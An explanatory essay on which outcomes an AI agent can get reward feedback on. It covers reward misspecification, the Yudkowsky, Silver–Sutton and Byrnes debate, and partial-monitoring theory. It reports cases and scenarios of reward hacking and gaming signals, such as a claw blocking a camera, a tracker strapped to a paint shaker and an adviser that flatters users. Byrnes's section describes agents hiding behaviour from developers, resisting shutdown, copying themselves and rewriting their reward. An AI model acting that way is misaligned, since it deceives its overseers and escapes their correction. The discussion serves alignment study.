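# Which outcomes that matter to people can an AI agent get feedback on?

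## What an agent can learn from its environment

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by acting on something outside itself. It may write and run programs, move a robot arm, or hold conversations and send messages on a person's behalf. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a numerical score for each attempt. Training then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely, so what the agent learns depends on where the score comes from. A coding agent gets feedback within seconds on whether its program ran. If an agent gives people advice, it soon gets feedback on whether they thanked it, but it may never get any on whether the advice was good.

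### Trial and reward

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the learner and decision-maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation (whatever information it gets about the state of the environment) and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a new observation and a reward, which is always a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Actions can be of any size, and the textbook's examples range from setting the voltage on a robot arm's motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school.

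*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to illustrate how an agent learns from its environment. The observation is the room temperature, the actions are to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, heating a cold room earns more reward than leaving it cold, so the policy gradually shifts towards heating it, without needing instructions on what the heater is for.

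An agent of this kind aims to maximize its total reward over time, not just the next reward. If the rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the usual target is the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With steps of one day and a γ of 0.99, a reward a year away counts about a fortieth as much as the same reward today.

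A language model's policy is a set of probabilities over what to write next, and training adjusts those probabilities by comparing attempts. Suppose a model writes sixteen solutions to a programming problem and four of them work. Training makes those four more probable and the other twelve less probable. If all sixteen work, or none does, every attempt has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Lambert reports that many developers therefore discard such problems in advance and keep the ones the model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. In any domain, an agent learns nothing from a reward that is the same whatever it does, even when the outcome matters greatly to people.

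### Outcome, signal and reward

An *outcome* is a state of the world that people care about, whether or not anything records it. A *signal* is what reaches the agent or its trainers, such as a sensor reading, a rating or a database entry. The *reward* is the number that somebody has chosen to compute from the signals. For a thermostat, the outcome is the owner's comfort, which the device does not measure. The signal is the thermometer reading, and the reward is the 1 or 0 that a formula computes from that reading. The three usually agree well enough, but they may not if the thermometer is in the hallway and the owner is in the study.

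An agent can get positive feedback for an outcome it hasn't achieved. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues in which a policy was trained to grab a ball with a claw while human supervisors judged its attempts through a camera. The policy learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was grasping the ball. It therefore received a high reward, although it never grasped the ball.

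Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match what the designer prefers. Gaining high reward by exploiting the mismatch is commonly called reward hacking. In the claw example, the signal was wrong about the outcome. A designer can also compute the wrong reward from accurate signals. Sutton and Barto warn against this using the example of a chess program, which they say should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them and lose the game.

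Sometimes the agent gets no feedback at all. Standard theory assumes that the agent always sees its reward, but Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) argue in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* that in practice it often does not. Their example is a robot that waters houseplants. It can learn from the owner's approval or from moisture sensors in the soil, but the owner is sometimes out, and a sensor in every pot may cost too much. The plants can still dry out when the robot gets no feedback. In the paper's mathematical model, reward that the agent doesn't see still counts towards what it ought to achieve.

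In one experiment, researchers put a robot in a simulated room with eight plants to water, where it could give up 0.2 points at any step to see its true reward. A robot that treated missing rewards as zeros kept giving up points throughout training. Another robot learned to predict the reward from the steps on which it had seen one, and it soon stopped requesting the reward but still watered properly. What it learned on the monitored steps carried over to the rest because a dry plant looks the same to the robot whether or not its reward is shown. In other trials, agents extrapolated to unmonitored situations and got the reward wrong. The researchers use the technical term "hopeless" for problems in which the agent never sees any reward, since any policy might then be the best one.

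### Seconds and years

Programming is one of the easier areas in which to get feedback. In one of Lambert's examples, a model must write a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, where each number in the series is the sum of the two before it. A checker runs the function on a few inputs with known answers and gives a reward of 1 if every answer is right and 0 if any is wrong. The check is quick, requires no human judgment, and works on any number of attempts. Training may return to the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times.

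Even here, the feedback doesn't fully measure the outcome. The sample solution in the book passes all its tests, but it repeats so much of its own work that an ordinary computer would need far longer than a human lifetime to reach the hundredth number. One more test with a time limit would catch this.

A 35-year-old bookkeeper who asks an AI system whether to retrain as a nurse can tell at once whether the reply is clear and polite. Whether the advice is good depends on how she copes with night shifts, how her back holds up, and what happens to bookkeeping in the meantime. Some of this will take years to find out. By then, a recession or a divorce may have affected her life more than the advice did, and the model that gave it will probably have been retired. Nobody can repeat the trial either, because she makes the decision only once, whereas the programming model attempted the same problem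 sixteen times.

### What a rating records

Where no automatic test exists, developers have mostly relied on people's judgements, using a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked answers, between four and nine for each prompt. A second model, the reward model, then learned to predict the rankings. It gives every answer a score, and it is trained so that the difference between two answers' scores matches the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. The language model then wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards answers that scored well. Raters preferred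 the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85 percent of the time.

One of the illustrative prompts in that work asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A contractor can rank several such lists by how sensible they sound, but the contractor is not the person who lost the enthusiasm, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may misjudge what a user wanted. Each training episode also ends once the reward model has scored the answer, so nothing that happens to the user afterwards can affect the reward. Early on, the team asked raters to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but dropped this because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. Raters instead looked for things visible on the page, such as violent content or language that denigrates a protected group.

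According to Lambert, whose account is current to late 2026, developers now combine human ratings with large amounts of training on problems that a program can check, and many products collect a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers, from users. Users are more likely than other raters to live with the results of the advice, but their ratings still usually record what they thought when they read the answer. Lambert calls the reward derived from human preferences "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome nobody can measure directly or in time.

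### A career adviser with 100,000 users

Suppose a company runs an AI career adviser that 100,000 people use. They tell it about their work, money and families. It asks questions, suggests jobs and courses, drafts applications and, with permission, sends them. The adviser is the agent. Its environment includes the users, employers, colleges and the labour market, nearly all of which it cannot observe. Its observations are what users type and what they let it read. An action might be making a recommendation, asking a question, or choosing the order in which to list three vacancies.

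A fair amount comes back to the company:

| Signal | When it arrives | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks, or a thumbs up | During the conversation | The user types or taps it |
| Clicks on a vacancy or course | Seconds to days | The app logs them |
| Applications sent | Days to weeks | The app logs those that go through it |
| Job offers | Weeks to months | The user reports them or shares the email |
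| Salary | Months, then year by year | The user enters it, if she chooses to |

The company must combine these signals into one number before it can train an adviser. It might award one point for a thumbs up and ten for a job offer, or it might ignore thanks and increase the reward with salary. The same signals could produce quite different advisers under these two rules. The first rewards an adviser for being agreeable and sending people after jobs they will easily get, while the second rewards it for pushing them towards higher-paid jobs.

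The table leaves out outcomes that produce no feedback, such as whether the user's life went better. If the bookkeeper becomes a nurse, the company may see her new salary, but it will not see whether she is glad she changed careers or what those years would have been like if she had stayed a bookkeeper.

The company also doesn't learn whether the choice was really hers, because a click on "apply" looks the same in the log whether she weighed four careers for a month or took the one the adviser kept listing first.

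A single user's history also can't show whether the adviser served different groups equally well, such as immigrants and the native-born, or people over fifty and people under thirty. That requires comparing many users, and the company may not know who belongs to which group. Ordinary operation of the service doesn't provide any of this information, though a survey, a longer record or a deliberate experiment might recover some of it.

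### Why the missing signals matter

Ngo and colleagues define the alignment problem as how to make sure that an AI system pursues goals that fit what people value or what is good for them, rather than goals nobody intended. A developer who trains by reward can act on people's interests only as far as the reward signals reflect them. Two policies for the career adviser could bring in the same thanks, offers and salaries, while only one leaves people in lives they would have chosen. Both would earn the same reward, so training would not separate them, as with the sixteen programs that all passed.

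If the worse policy earns slightly more thanks, perhaps because it flatters, training will favour it even though no one at the company wanted that. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical, in which a policy that is rewarded for producing widely used software builds addictive interfaces or finds ways to bias user feedback.

The feedback an agent can get may differ between outcomes that matter to people, such as health, learning, income, wellbeing, autonomy, fairness and the long-run flourishing of a person or a society, so each needs to be considered separately. Where feedback is late, distorted or absent, developers still have to train on a substitute, and somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. Some researchers would replace raters' judgements with grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. How much that would help depends on whether the agent can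 get feedback on the consequences people care about most.

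## The dispute over whether the world corrects an agent's goals

The case for grounded rewards is that an agent learns more from the consequences of its actions than from somebody's opinion of them. Researchers disagree about how much it can learn this way. An agent that acts in the world discovers many of its mistaken beliefs because its predictions fail. It is less clear whether an agent that predicts well but pursues the wrong goal would discover that error too.

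### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the world corrects an agent's beliefs but not its goals. The essay lists reasons to expect that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. Points 18 to 21 deal with feedback, and a reader can assess them without accepting the essay's conclusion.

Point 21 starts with how training corrects beliefs, which Yudkowsky describes by saying that reality "hits back". Suppose the career adviser expects a hospital to answer an application within a week, but the hospital takes five. Training can measure the gap between the prediction and the result, and it adjusts the model in the direction that would have made the gap smaller. Since there is roughly one right answer to how long hospitals take, advisers that begin with different mistakes end up with similar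 estimates.

Goals have no such single answer. When good advice also earns thanks, an adviser that only wants thanks scores as well as one that wants users to have careers they are glad to have. The first adviser may behave differently only after release, when it meets someone who would welcome the wrong advice. Yudkowsky adds that many different goals are stable under reflection, so an agent with one of them could examine itself carefully and find no reason to give it up.

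Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes only for how many copies of themselves they left in later generations. It produced people whose abilities kept working in circumstances their ancestors never met, including on the Moon. Their goals did not carry over in the same way. Many people who have contraception use it, even though it reduces the number of gene copies they leave. He concludes that once a system becomes generally capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations further than its alignment will.

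Natural selection is a single case, and machine training differs from it in ways that might matter. Developers can look at what a model does and change the reward, whereas natural selection had no designer to notice problems. Yudkowsky expected people to point to differences between the two processes, and replied that evolution was the only known case of such a process producing a general intelligence.

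Points 18 to 20 concern the reward signal. Point 18 is that an action can raise the reward by interfering with whatever produces it, such as by deceiving or replacing the people who give the scores, and that the agent cannot tell that reward from one it earned honestly. The claw that blocked the camera is a small example.

Point 19 extends this to instruments. Yudkowsky gives the example of a webcam, saying nobody knows a way to score its picture so that a high score guarantees the people outside the frame are safe. He allows that a trained system might accidentally come to care about things beyond its sensors, as humans partly do, but says there is no known way to make this happen on purpose.

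Another problem with human judges is that their mistakes follow patterns (point 20). If raters tend to score confident advice above hesitant advice, regardless of which is right, the reward model that best predicts their ratings will do the same. An adviser that searches for the highest-scoring answer will tend to choose answers that raters overrate.

The dispute depends largely on how reliable a feedback signal has to be. A thermometer in the hallway measures comfort in the study imperfectly, but the thermostat still heats the house. A signal may be right about nearly everything an agent tries and wrong about a few things it has not tried, so the danger grows as the agent gets better at finding these exceptions. Yudkowsky is writing about agents powerful enough to find them, and he accepts that the problems do not appear in the same form in everyday machine learning. His argument establishes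 that signals can fail, but not how often they fail for weaker agents.

### Who supplies the correction

Critics object that training can correct a preference just as it corrects a belief. Training corrects a model through the loss, a number that measures how far each answer falls short, and developers decide what goes into it. If they devote half the training examples to honest and dishonest conduct, a model that prefers to lie will be penalized as surely as one that gets a date wrong. Trainers can also make finer corrections as the model improves. Once it has learned not to lie, they can penalize it for truthfully telling a violent man where his wife is hiding.

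Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument reply that false beliefs are easier to correct than bad goals. Somebody who reasons badly about economics will probably reason badly about medicine too, so correction in one subject helps in others, and developers do not have to supply every fact. Concern for users does not improve with reasoning in the same way, because an adviser can become much better at forecasting wages without caring any more about the people who earn them. Trainers therefore have to correct its goals themselves, and they can do so only where they can tell a good action from a bad one. They can recognise a lie in a transcript, but they cannot mark down today's advice because the bookkeeper will regret it in six years, and they could not mark down an action that killed them all.

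Even a correct score is weak evidence of the model's reasons. An adviser that is honest only because it expects to be checked gets the same score as one that would be honest anyway.

Correcting a belief or a goal depends on whether evidence gets back to the agent or its trainers, so the two are more alike here than the phrase "hits back" suggests. Whether the bookkeeper would be glad to be a nurse is a question of fact, but an adviser can be wrong about it for years if nobody tells the company how she is doing. A preference for fast programs is easy to correct, because a clock can time the programs.

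A capable agent can still work out facts that nobody has told it. It might learn a lot about which bookkeepers enjoy nursing by reading memoirs and surveys. But training by reward will push it to act on that knowledge only if the reward depends on how the bookkeeper fares, which somebody then has to find out.

### Grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton are more optimistic about the feedback an agent can get from the world. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

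Their main concern is capability. They argue that an agent trained on human judgements cannot learn new strategies whose merit its raters don't see, because the raters will give those strategies low scores. As an alternative, they cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. The checker could accept a valid proof even if no mathematician would have thought of it.

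Silver and Sutton want to extend this approach far beyond mathematics. They use the word "prejudgement" for the usual kind of human rating, in which an expert looks at an action and decides whether it is good before anyone knows what it led to. A grounded reward comes from what happened afterwards. These are some of their examples:

| The agent's task | Grounded signal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a user's health | Resting heart rate, sleep duration, activity levels | Wearable devices |
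| Teach a language | Exam results | An examiner |
| Reduce global warming | Carbon dioxide levels | Measurements of the real world |
| Find a stronger material | Tensile strength, stiffness | A materials simulator |
| Improve headache medication | Reported pain | The patient |
| Suggest better recipes | Whether the cake was tasty | The person who ate it |

People can be the source of a grounded reward, as the patient and the cake-eater are, when they report a consequence they have experienced. An expert who only reads a cake recipe is prejudging it. The bookkeeper also prejudges the advice to retrain when she gives it a thumbs up on reading it, although she is the person it affects. Her report after a year on the wards would be grounded.

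A grounded signal can still be the wrong one to reward. Silver and Sutton's longer list of available signals includes likes, sales and profit alongside hunger and pain. An adviser that maximised its company's profit would have a grounded reward but might not help its users. It takes separate evidence to establish how closely exam results follow learning, or heart rate follows health.

Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn over much longer periods. A health agent might follow a user's sleep and diet for many months, and accept an action that does some harm at first if it helps later. With daily time steps and a discount factor of 0.9997, a reward six years away counts about half as much as one today, so a career agent could recommend retraining that lowers a user's salary at first but leads to a better career. To give that reward, though, the company running the agent would still have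 to be in touch with the user after six years.

### A reward that the user can adjust

Users want different things, and an agent that maximised one fixed signal could hardly serve them all. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a two-level scheme. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward, which the agent learns to maximise by trial and error. The network might compute this reward from heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or from exam results if the user asks to learn Spanish. The system then adjusts the network using feedback from the user, such as how satisfied they are.

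In a simplified version with signals s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, the reward is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ, where each weight w sets how much its signal counts. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights that lead the agent to the policy that satisfies users most.

Suppose the career adviser at first earns 10 points for each job offer a user receives and 1 point for each extra $1,000 of yearly salary. Advising a user to apply for jobs that are easy to get brings two offers and no rise, for 20 points. Advising her to retrain brings one offer and a rise of $8,000, for 18 points, so the adviser learns to recommend the easy jobs. Users then complain that these jobs lead nowhere. The system doubles the weight on salary, and retraining now earns 26 points, while the easy jobs still earn 20. Nobody had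 to assess individual pieces of advice, which is why Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning.

The scheme can respond only to what a signal measures or what users notice and report. If the bookkeeper chose nursing only because the adviser kept listing it first, she may still be content, and then nothing would prompt the system to change.

How the company defines satisfaction also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared user reactions to Meta's AI assistant and found that "love" reactions best predicted whether people would still be using it in their second week. A company has good reason to want to know this, but people return to a service for many reasons besides being better off.

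Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They expect the adjustable reward to offset some of this risk. If an agent making paperclips began to cause concern, its reward could be changed before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games the system. They add that, as with people, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

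### Byrnes's fitness cases

Correction of this kind works only if the agent allows it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a sufficiently capable agent would not. Byrnes, who works on alignment for agents trained by reinforcement learning, agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will be trained this way, but he objects to the rewards they propose.

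If a user asks to get fitter, an agent whose reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps could get more reward by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise, and by preventing anyone from switching the agent off. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could take it and attach it to a machine that shakes tins of paint. It could also drug the user to make them sleep longer. An agent whose reward is a Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner.

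The tracker on the paint shaker gives false readings because nobody has taken the steps. Under forced exercise, the readings are accurate and the user may be fitter, but the reward doesn't account for the user's freedom. A better tracker would prevent the false readings but not the coercion.

User feedback ought to help in that case, because a person forced onto a treadmill would complain. Silver made this argument on Google DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He said that an agent would change course as soon as its paperclip-making began to upset people, if its overall goal was to support human well-being and it understood their signs of distress. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that feedback is one more signal that a capable agent could raise by forcing people to give good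 feedback or by altering them so that they show less distress.

He makes a similar objection to the two-level scheme. As he understands it, the user presses something like a "good" or "bad" button to set the weights on, say, a hundred measurements, and those weights determine the reward function. He calls the range of possible functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every one of them would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help.

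That conclusion depends on how powerful the agent is. A career adviser that can only send messages and applications cannot force anyone into nursing. Some weightings would serve its users better than others, and users' complaints would help the company find the better ones.

Such an adviser could still exploit its reward in smaller ways. If each job offer earns ten points, it can score more by steering people into jobs with high turnover, because they will soon be back for another offer. If users enter their own salaries, it can send reminders only to those who have probably had a rise. A company that looked only at the reward would think the adviser was improving.

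### When trial and error stops working

Developers already have a routine for problems like these, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In his example, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. Its designers could then reward it for passing markers along the route. Byrnes thinks this approach works well today and will keep working for a while.

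Byrnes expects this loop to fail once an agent plans well enough to take its developers into account. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to switch it off if they see certain behaviour can plan around them. It can hide the behaviour until they are no longer able to switch it off, perhaps because it has copied itself to other computers. Warning signs before then might not help much, because Byrnes expects developers to use the same loop to suppress the signs and wrongly conclude that they have solved the problem.

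A shorter horizon might remove the motive. Byrnes considers an agent whose only goal is to improve the user's fitness over the next hour. Such an agent would have much less to gain from seizing control, but he objects that it would also lose the ability to make good long-term plans, one of the main attractions of learning from experience. A career adviser limited to an hour would lose a great deal, since nothing that happens in that time shows whether nursing suited the bookkeeper. Outcomes that take years to appear require a long horizon, which gives an agent more reason to guard against interruption.

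Byrnes supports his prediction mainly by reasoning about what a good planner would do, and he does not say at what level of ability the loop would fail. He limits the argument to agents whose motives come almost wholly from reinforcement learning. He takes the apparent kindness of language models as some evidence of real kindness, because they first learn to predict human text and inherit much of their behaviour from the people who wrote it. He saw this weakening in 2025, as developers added more reinforcement learning.

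A reader commented on the essay that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems. Byrnes replied that a model can learn that flagrant lying and cheating are bad in the same way it can learn to prefer right answers in mathematics, because both signals are readily available. He was concerned about later agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. However, his answer doesn't cover cheating that is hard to spot. For example, an adviser could favour high-turnover jobs without ever writing a sentence that a trainer would mark as dishonest.

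Sutton is sceptical of such fears in general. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked why people were already worried about AIs that don't exist yet, and whether they were treating these AIs as a threatening "other". Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton make many predictions about such AIs in their paper, based on how the AIs would learn. That seems a fair answer, since if this kind of reasoning is sound for predicting the AIs' abilities, it can hardly be ruled out for predicting their motives.

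### What Silver and Sutton have built since

Both men have since founded companies to pursue learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind and now leads Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that four of the six people it later named as co-founders were Silver's colleagues at DeepMind.

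Huang and Lin explain the company's plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia Capital, one of the investors. The company takes the "era of experience" as its guide, and its system will learn without pre-training or human data in "a world built to teach it". Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund that has also invested, says the company aims to push the frontiers of science and technology.

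A system that has learned nothing from human text would lack the source of kindness that Byrnes finds in language models. The built world could provide rewards for proofs, designs and motor skills, but it could provide feedback on whether people were better off only if it contained people or very good imitations of them. Huang and Lin do not say what the rewards will be.

Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they believe that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. If they are right, an agent that gives career advice will not be able to learn how careers turn out from simulations alone, and will have to wait for the outcomes of real careers.

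In 2025, Silver and Sutton similarly noted that new drugs need trials, which take time. They counted this delay as a possible safety benefit because it might slow AI's self-improvement. For a career adviser, a similar delay means that a mistake can affect many more users before anyone discovers it.

### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

The dispute mixes two questions. One is whether any available signal scores good actions higher than bad ones. The other is whether an agent trained on such a signal would come to care about the outcome it reflects.

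Reward hacking, as with the tracker on the paint shaker, exploits a wrong reward. Byrnes also calls this outer misalignment, or specification gaming. Inner misalignment, which he also calls goal misgeneralization, can happen even when the reward is right. An agent cannot look up the reward for a plan it has not yet carried out, so it relies on an estimate learned from past experience, which may be badly wrong about a new kind of plan.

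Byrnes's clearest example is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would trigger the brain's reward system, because they do not want to become addicted. They act on their learned judgement instead of seeking the reward. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as when someone with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible for the person, but similar behaviour in an AI agent would worry a designer who had written the agent's reward and was relying on it to predict what the agent would do.

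Developers can tell the two failures apart by checking what score the bad behaviour received. Suppose the company could measure exactly how each user's life has gone after five years, and trains the adviser on people who retrained when hospitals were hiring. The adviser learns to recommend nursing. Hospitals then stop hiring, but the adviser keeps recommending nursing, and people who follow its advice cannot find work. This advice correctly receives a low reward, so the fault lies in what the adviser learned. If the company had instead rewarded enrolments in nursing courses, the same advice would have scored well, and the fault would lie in the reward.

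If the reward is correct, further training can repair the adviser once the new results come in, but that takes five years and doesn't help the users it has already misled. Byrnes is concerned about plans for which any later correction would come too late, such as an agent's plan to escape or to rewrite its own reward function.

Yudkowsky's points 18 and 20 are about whether a correct signal exists. Point 21 is mostly about what an agent learns from that signal. So is his earlier point 16, where he argues that even hard training on an exact measure does not produce a system that pursues that measure in new circumstances. Silver and Sutton's scheme addresses the first question by offering ways to find and adjust a reward, but it gives little reason to think that an agent trained on that reward would want what its users want.

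Accurate feedback on an outcome would be valuable even if nobody knew how to make an agent care about that outcome. A company that knew how its users fared could compare two AI advisers and withdraw the worse one, however it had trained them. Without that information, it could not train an adviser to improve users' lives or check whether the adviser had improved them.

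## When an outcome can be learned from

No company can see everything that happens to its users, but it may still be able to learn enough from what it does see. Partial monitoring is a branch of learning theory about agents that never see how much harm their actions did and have to infer it from other signals. The theory gives an exact condition for when those signals are enough, and it shows how much extra harm the agent will do while it learns.

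### Losses and signals

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) describes partial monitoring as a game of *n* rounds between a learner and an adversary. Before play starts, the adversary secretly chooses an outcome for every round. In each round the learner picks an action. The action and the outcome together determine a loss and a signal, but the learner sees only the signal. It knows in advance what loss and signal each combination of action and outcome would produce. The adversary is included so that guarantees hold for every sequence of outcomes it could choose, including the one that actually happens.

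Suppose each user of the career adviser is keen on a particular job. The adviser can either flatter her by saying she would be great at it or be frank and dwell on the drawbacks. If the job would suit her, flattery does no harm, while frankness does 0.4 units of harm because it may put her off. If the job would not suit her, frankness does no harm and flattery does 1 unit. She thanks the adviser in all four cases.

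| | The job suits her | The job does not suit her |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering advice | Loss 0, signal "thanks" | Loss 1, signal "thanks" |
| Frank advice | Loss 0.4, signal "thanks" | Loss 0, signal "thanks" |

*Regret* is how much worse the learner has done in total than the best fixed action would have. Suppose 20,000 of the adviser's 100,000 users want jobs that don't suit them. Flattering everyone would lose 20,000 points, and being frank with everyone would lose 0.4 × 80,000, or 32,000. Flattery is therefore the best fixed action, and an adviser that was always frank would have a regret of 12,000. Low regret means only that no fixed action would have done much better. An adviser that always flattered would have zero regret, even though it encouraged 20,000 people to take the wrong job.

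### Why thanks are not enough

An adviser whose only feedback is thanks can guarantee very little. To find the exact limit, let *q* be the average share of users to whom it gives frank advice. Nothing the adviser sees depends on whether the jobs suit people, so *q* must be the same whoever its users are.

If every job suits, flattering everyone would lose nothing, and the adviser's regret is 0.4*q* per user. If no job suits, being frank with everyone would lose nothing, and its regret is 1 − *q* per user. Raising *q* makes the first figure worse and the second better, so the best guarantee comes where they are equal:

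0.4*q* = 1 − *q*, which gives *q* = 5/7 and a regret of 2/7 in both cases.

No method can guarantee an average regret below 2/7 per user, or about 0.29. An adviser that is frank with a random five users in seven achieves this, and a more intelligent adviser could not improve on it if its only feedback were thanks. In the theory, games like this are called hopeless because the lowest total regret that can be guaranteed grows in proportion to the number of users. It is about 28,600 for 100,000 users and twice that for 200,000.

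The adviser could do better if it already knew roughly how many such jobs turn out badly, perhaps from published surveys of job satisfaction. But that knowledge would come from a signal that somebody collected and that the table leaves out.

### Global and local observability

Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that estimating the difference between two actions' losses is enough to choose between them, so the adviser doesn't have to know the loss from each kind of advice. The loss from flattery minus the loss from frankness is −0.4 when the job suits the person and 1 when it does not. The adviser needs to know whether this difference is positive or negative on average.

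Two actions *a* and *b* are *globally observable* if there is a way of assigning a number *v* to each action and signal so that, for every outcome *o*,

Σ *v*(*c*, signal from *c* under *o*) = loss of *a* under *o* − loss of *b* under *o*,

where the sum runs over every available action *c*. In the game with only thanks, the left-hand side is *v*(flattering, thanks) + *v*(frank, thanks). That is the same number for both outcomes, so it can't equal −0.4 for one and 1 for the other.

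The equation has a solution if the agent can also take a third action, a follow-up study that finds out whether the job suited the user. The agent loses 1 point for each user studied, whatever the answer. In the solution, *v* is −0.4 when a study finds that the job suited the user, 1 when it finds that it did not, and 0 for thanks.

To use this, the company could study a random one in fifty of its users and multiply the results by fifty. Suppose it has 1,000 users, studies 20, and finds 6 unsuitable jobs and 14 suitable ones. The sum is 6 × 1 − 14 × 0.4 = 0.4. Multiplying by 50 gives 20 points, so flattery is an estimated 0.02 points worse per user than frankness. If one more of the 20 jobs had been suitable, the estimate would have been −0.05, which favours flattery. The method is right on average, but the company would need to study many more than 20 users to rely on it.

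An outcome is an *observable outcome* if a learner can estimate how actions differ in their effect on it, using the signals that some available actions produce. In this game, flattery never produces a useful signal, but the company can still discover what flattery does from the signals that other actions produce.

*Local observability* is a stricter condition on where the information comes from. Two actions are called neighbours if they can tie for best. Flattering and frank advice are neighbours because they tie when two-sevenths of the jobs are unsuitable, where each loses 2/7 per user on average. A game is locally observable if the learner can compare any two neighbours using only their own signals, or those of an action that is just as good when they tie. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) explains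 the difference as one of efficiency. In a locally observable game, the learner can compare two actions using only signals from actions that perform at least as well as those two, so finding out which is better adds only a small loss.

These two conditions determine how fast regret must grow. Whatever the numbers in the tables, a game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes:

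| Class | Condition | Lowest regret that a method can guarantee over *n* rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever the outcomes | Zero |
| Easy | Locally observable | Grows as √*n* |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | Grows as *n*^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | Grows as *n* |

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) established this for games with two outcomes, apart from some special cases. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the proof for all finite games in 2018. No finite game falls between the classes, so the best regret that a method can guarantee never grows as *n*^0.6, for example.

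### The price of finding out

The option of a follow-up study makes the career adviser's game hard in this sense. Running a study is always worse than giving the better kind of advice, and the only feedback from giving advice is still thanks.

A rough calculation shows where *n*^(2/3) comes from. Suppose the share of unsuitable jobs differs from the tie point of 2/7 by a small amount *d*. The two kinds of advice then differ by 1.4*d* per user. Random samples have errors that shrink with the square root of their size, so it takes about 1/*d*² studies to tell which side of the tie point the share is on. Each study loses 1 point where good advice would have lost about 2/7, so the studies cost something like 1/*d*² in total. If the company doesn't do them, it may give the worse advice to everyone, at a cost of about *dn*. The company is in the worst position when these two costs are equal:

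1/*d*² = *dn*, which gives *d* = *n*^(−1/3) and a cost of *n*^(2/3) either way.

For 100,000 users, *n*^(2/3) is about 2,150. The company can keep its regret to roughly this order by studying about that many randomly chosen users and giving everyone else whichever advice looks better.

Without the study, the adviser could still learn the truth if frank advice itself revealed it. For example, users who have heard about the drawbacks of a job might write back to say whether those drawbacks bothered them. The adviser still needs about 1/*d*² observations, but each now involves a loss of at most 1.4*d*, because near the tie point frank advice is almost as good as flattery. The total loss from the observations is about 1/*d*² × *d*, or 1/*d*. Setting this equal to *dn* gives *d* = 1/√*n* and a loss of √*n*, which is about 316 for 100,000 users. This game is easy, even though users who get flattering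 advice still only say thanks.

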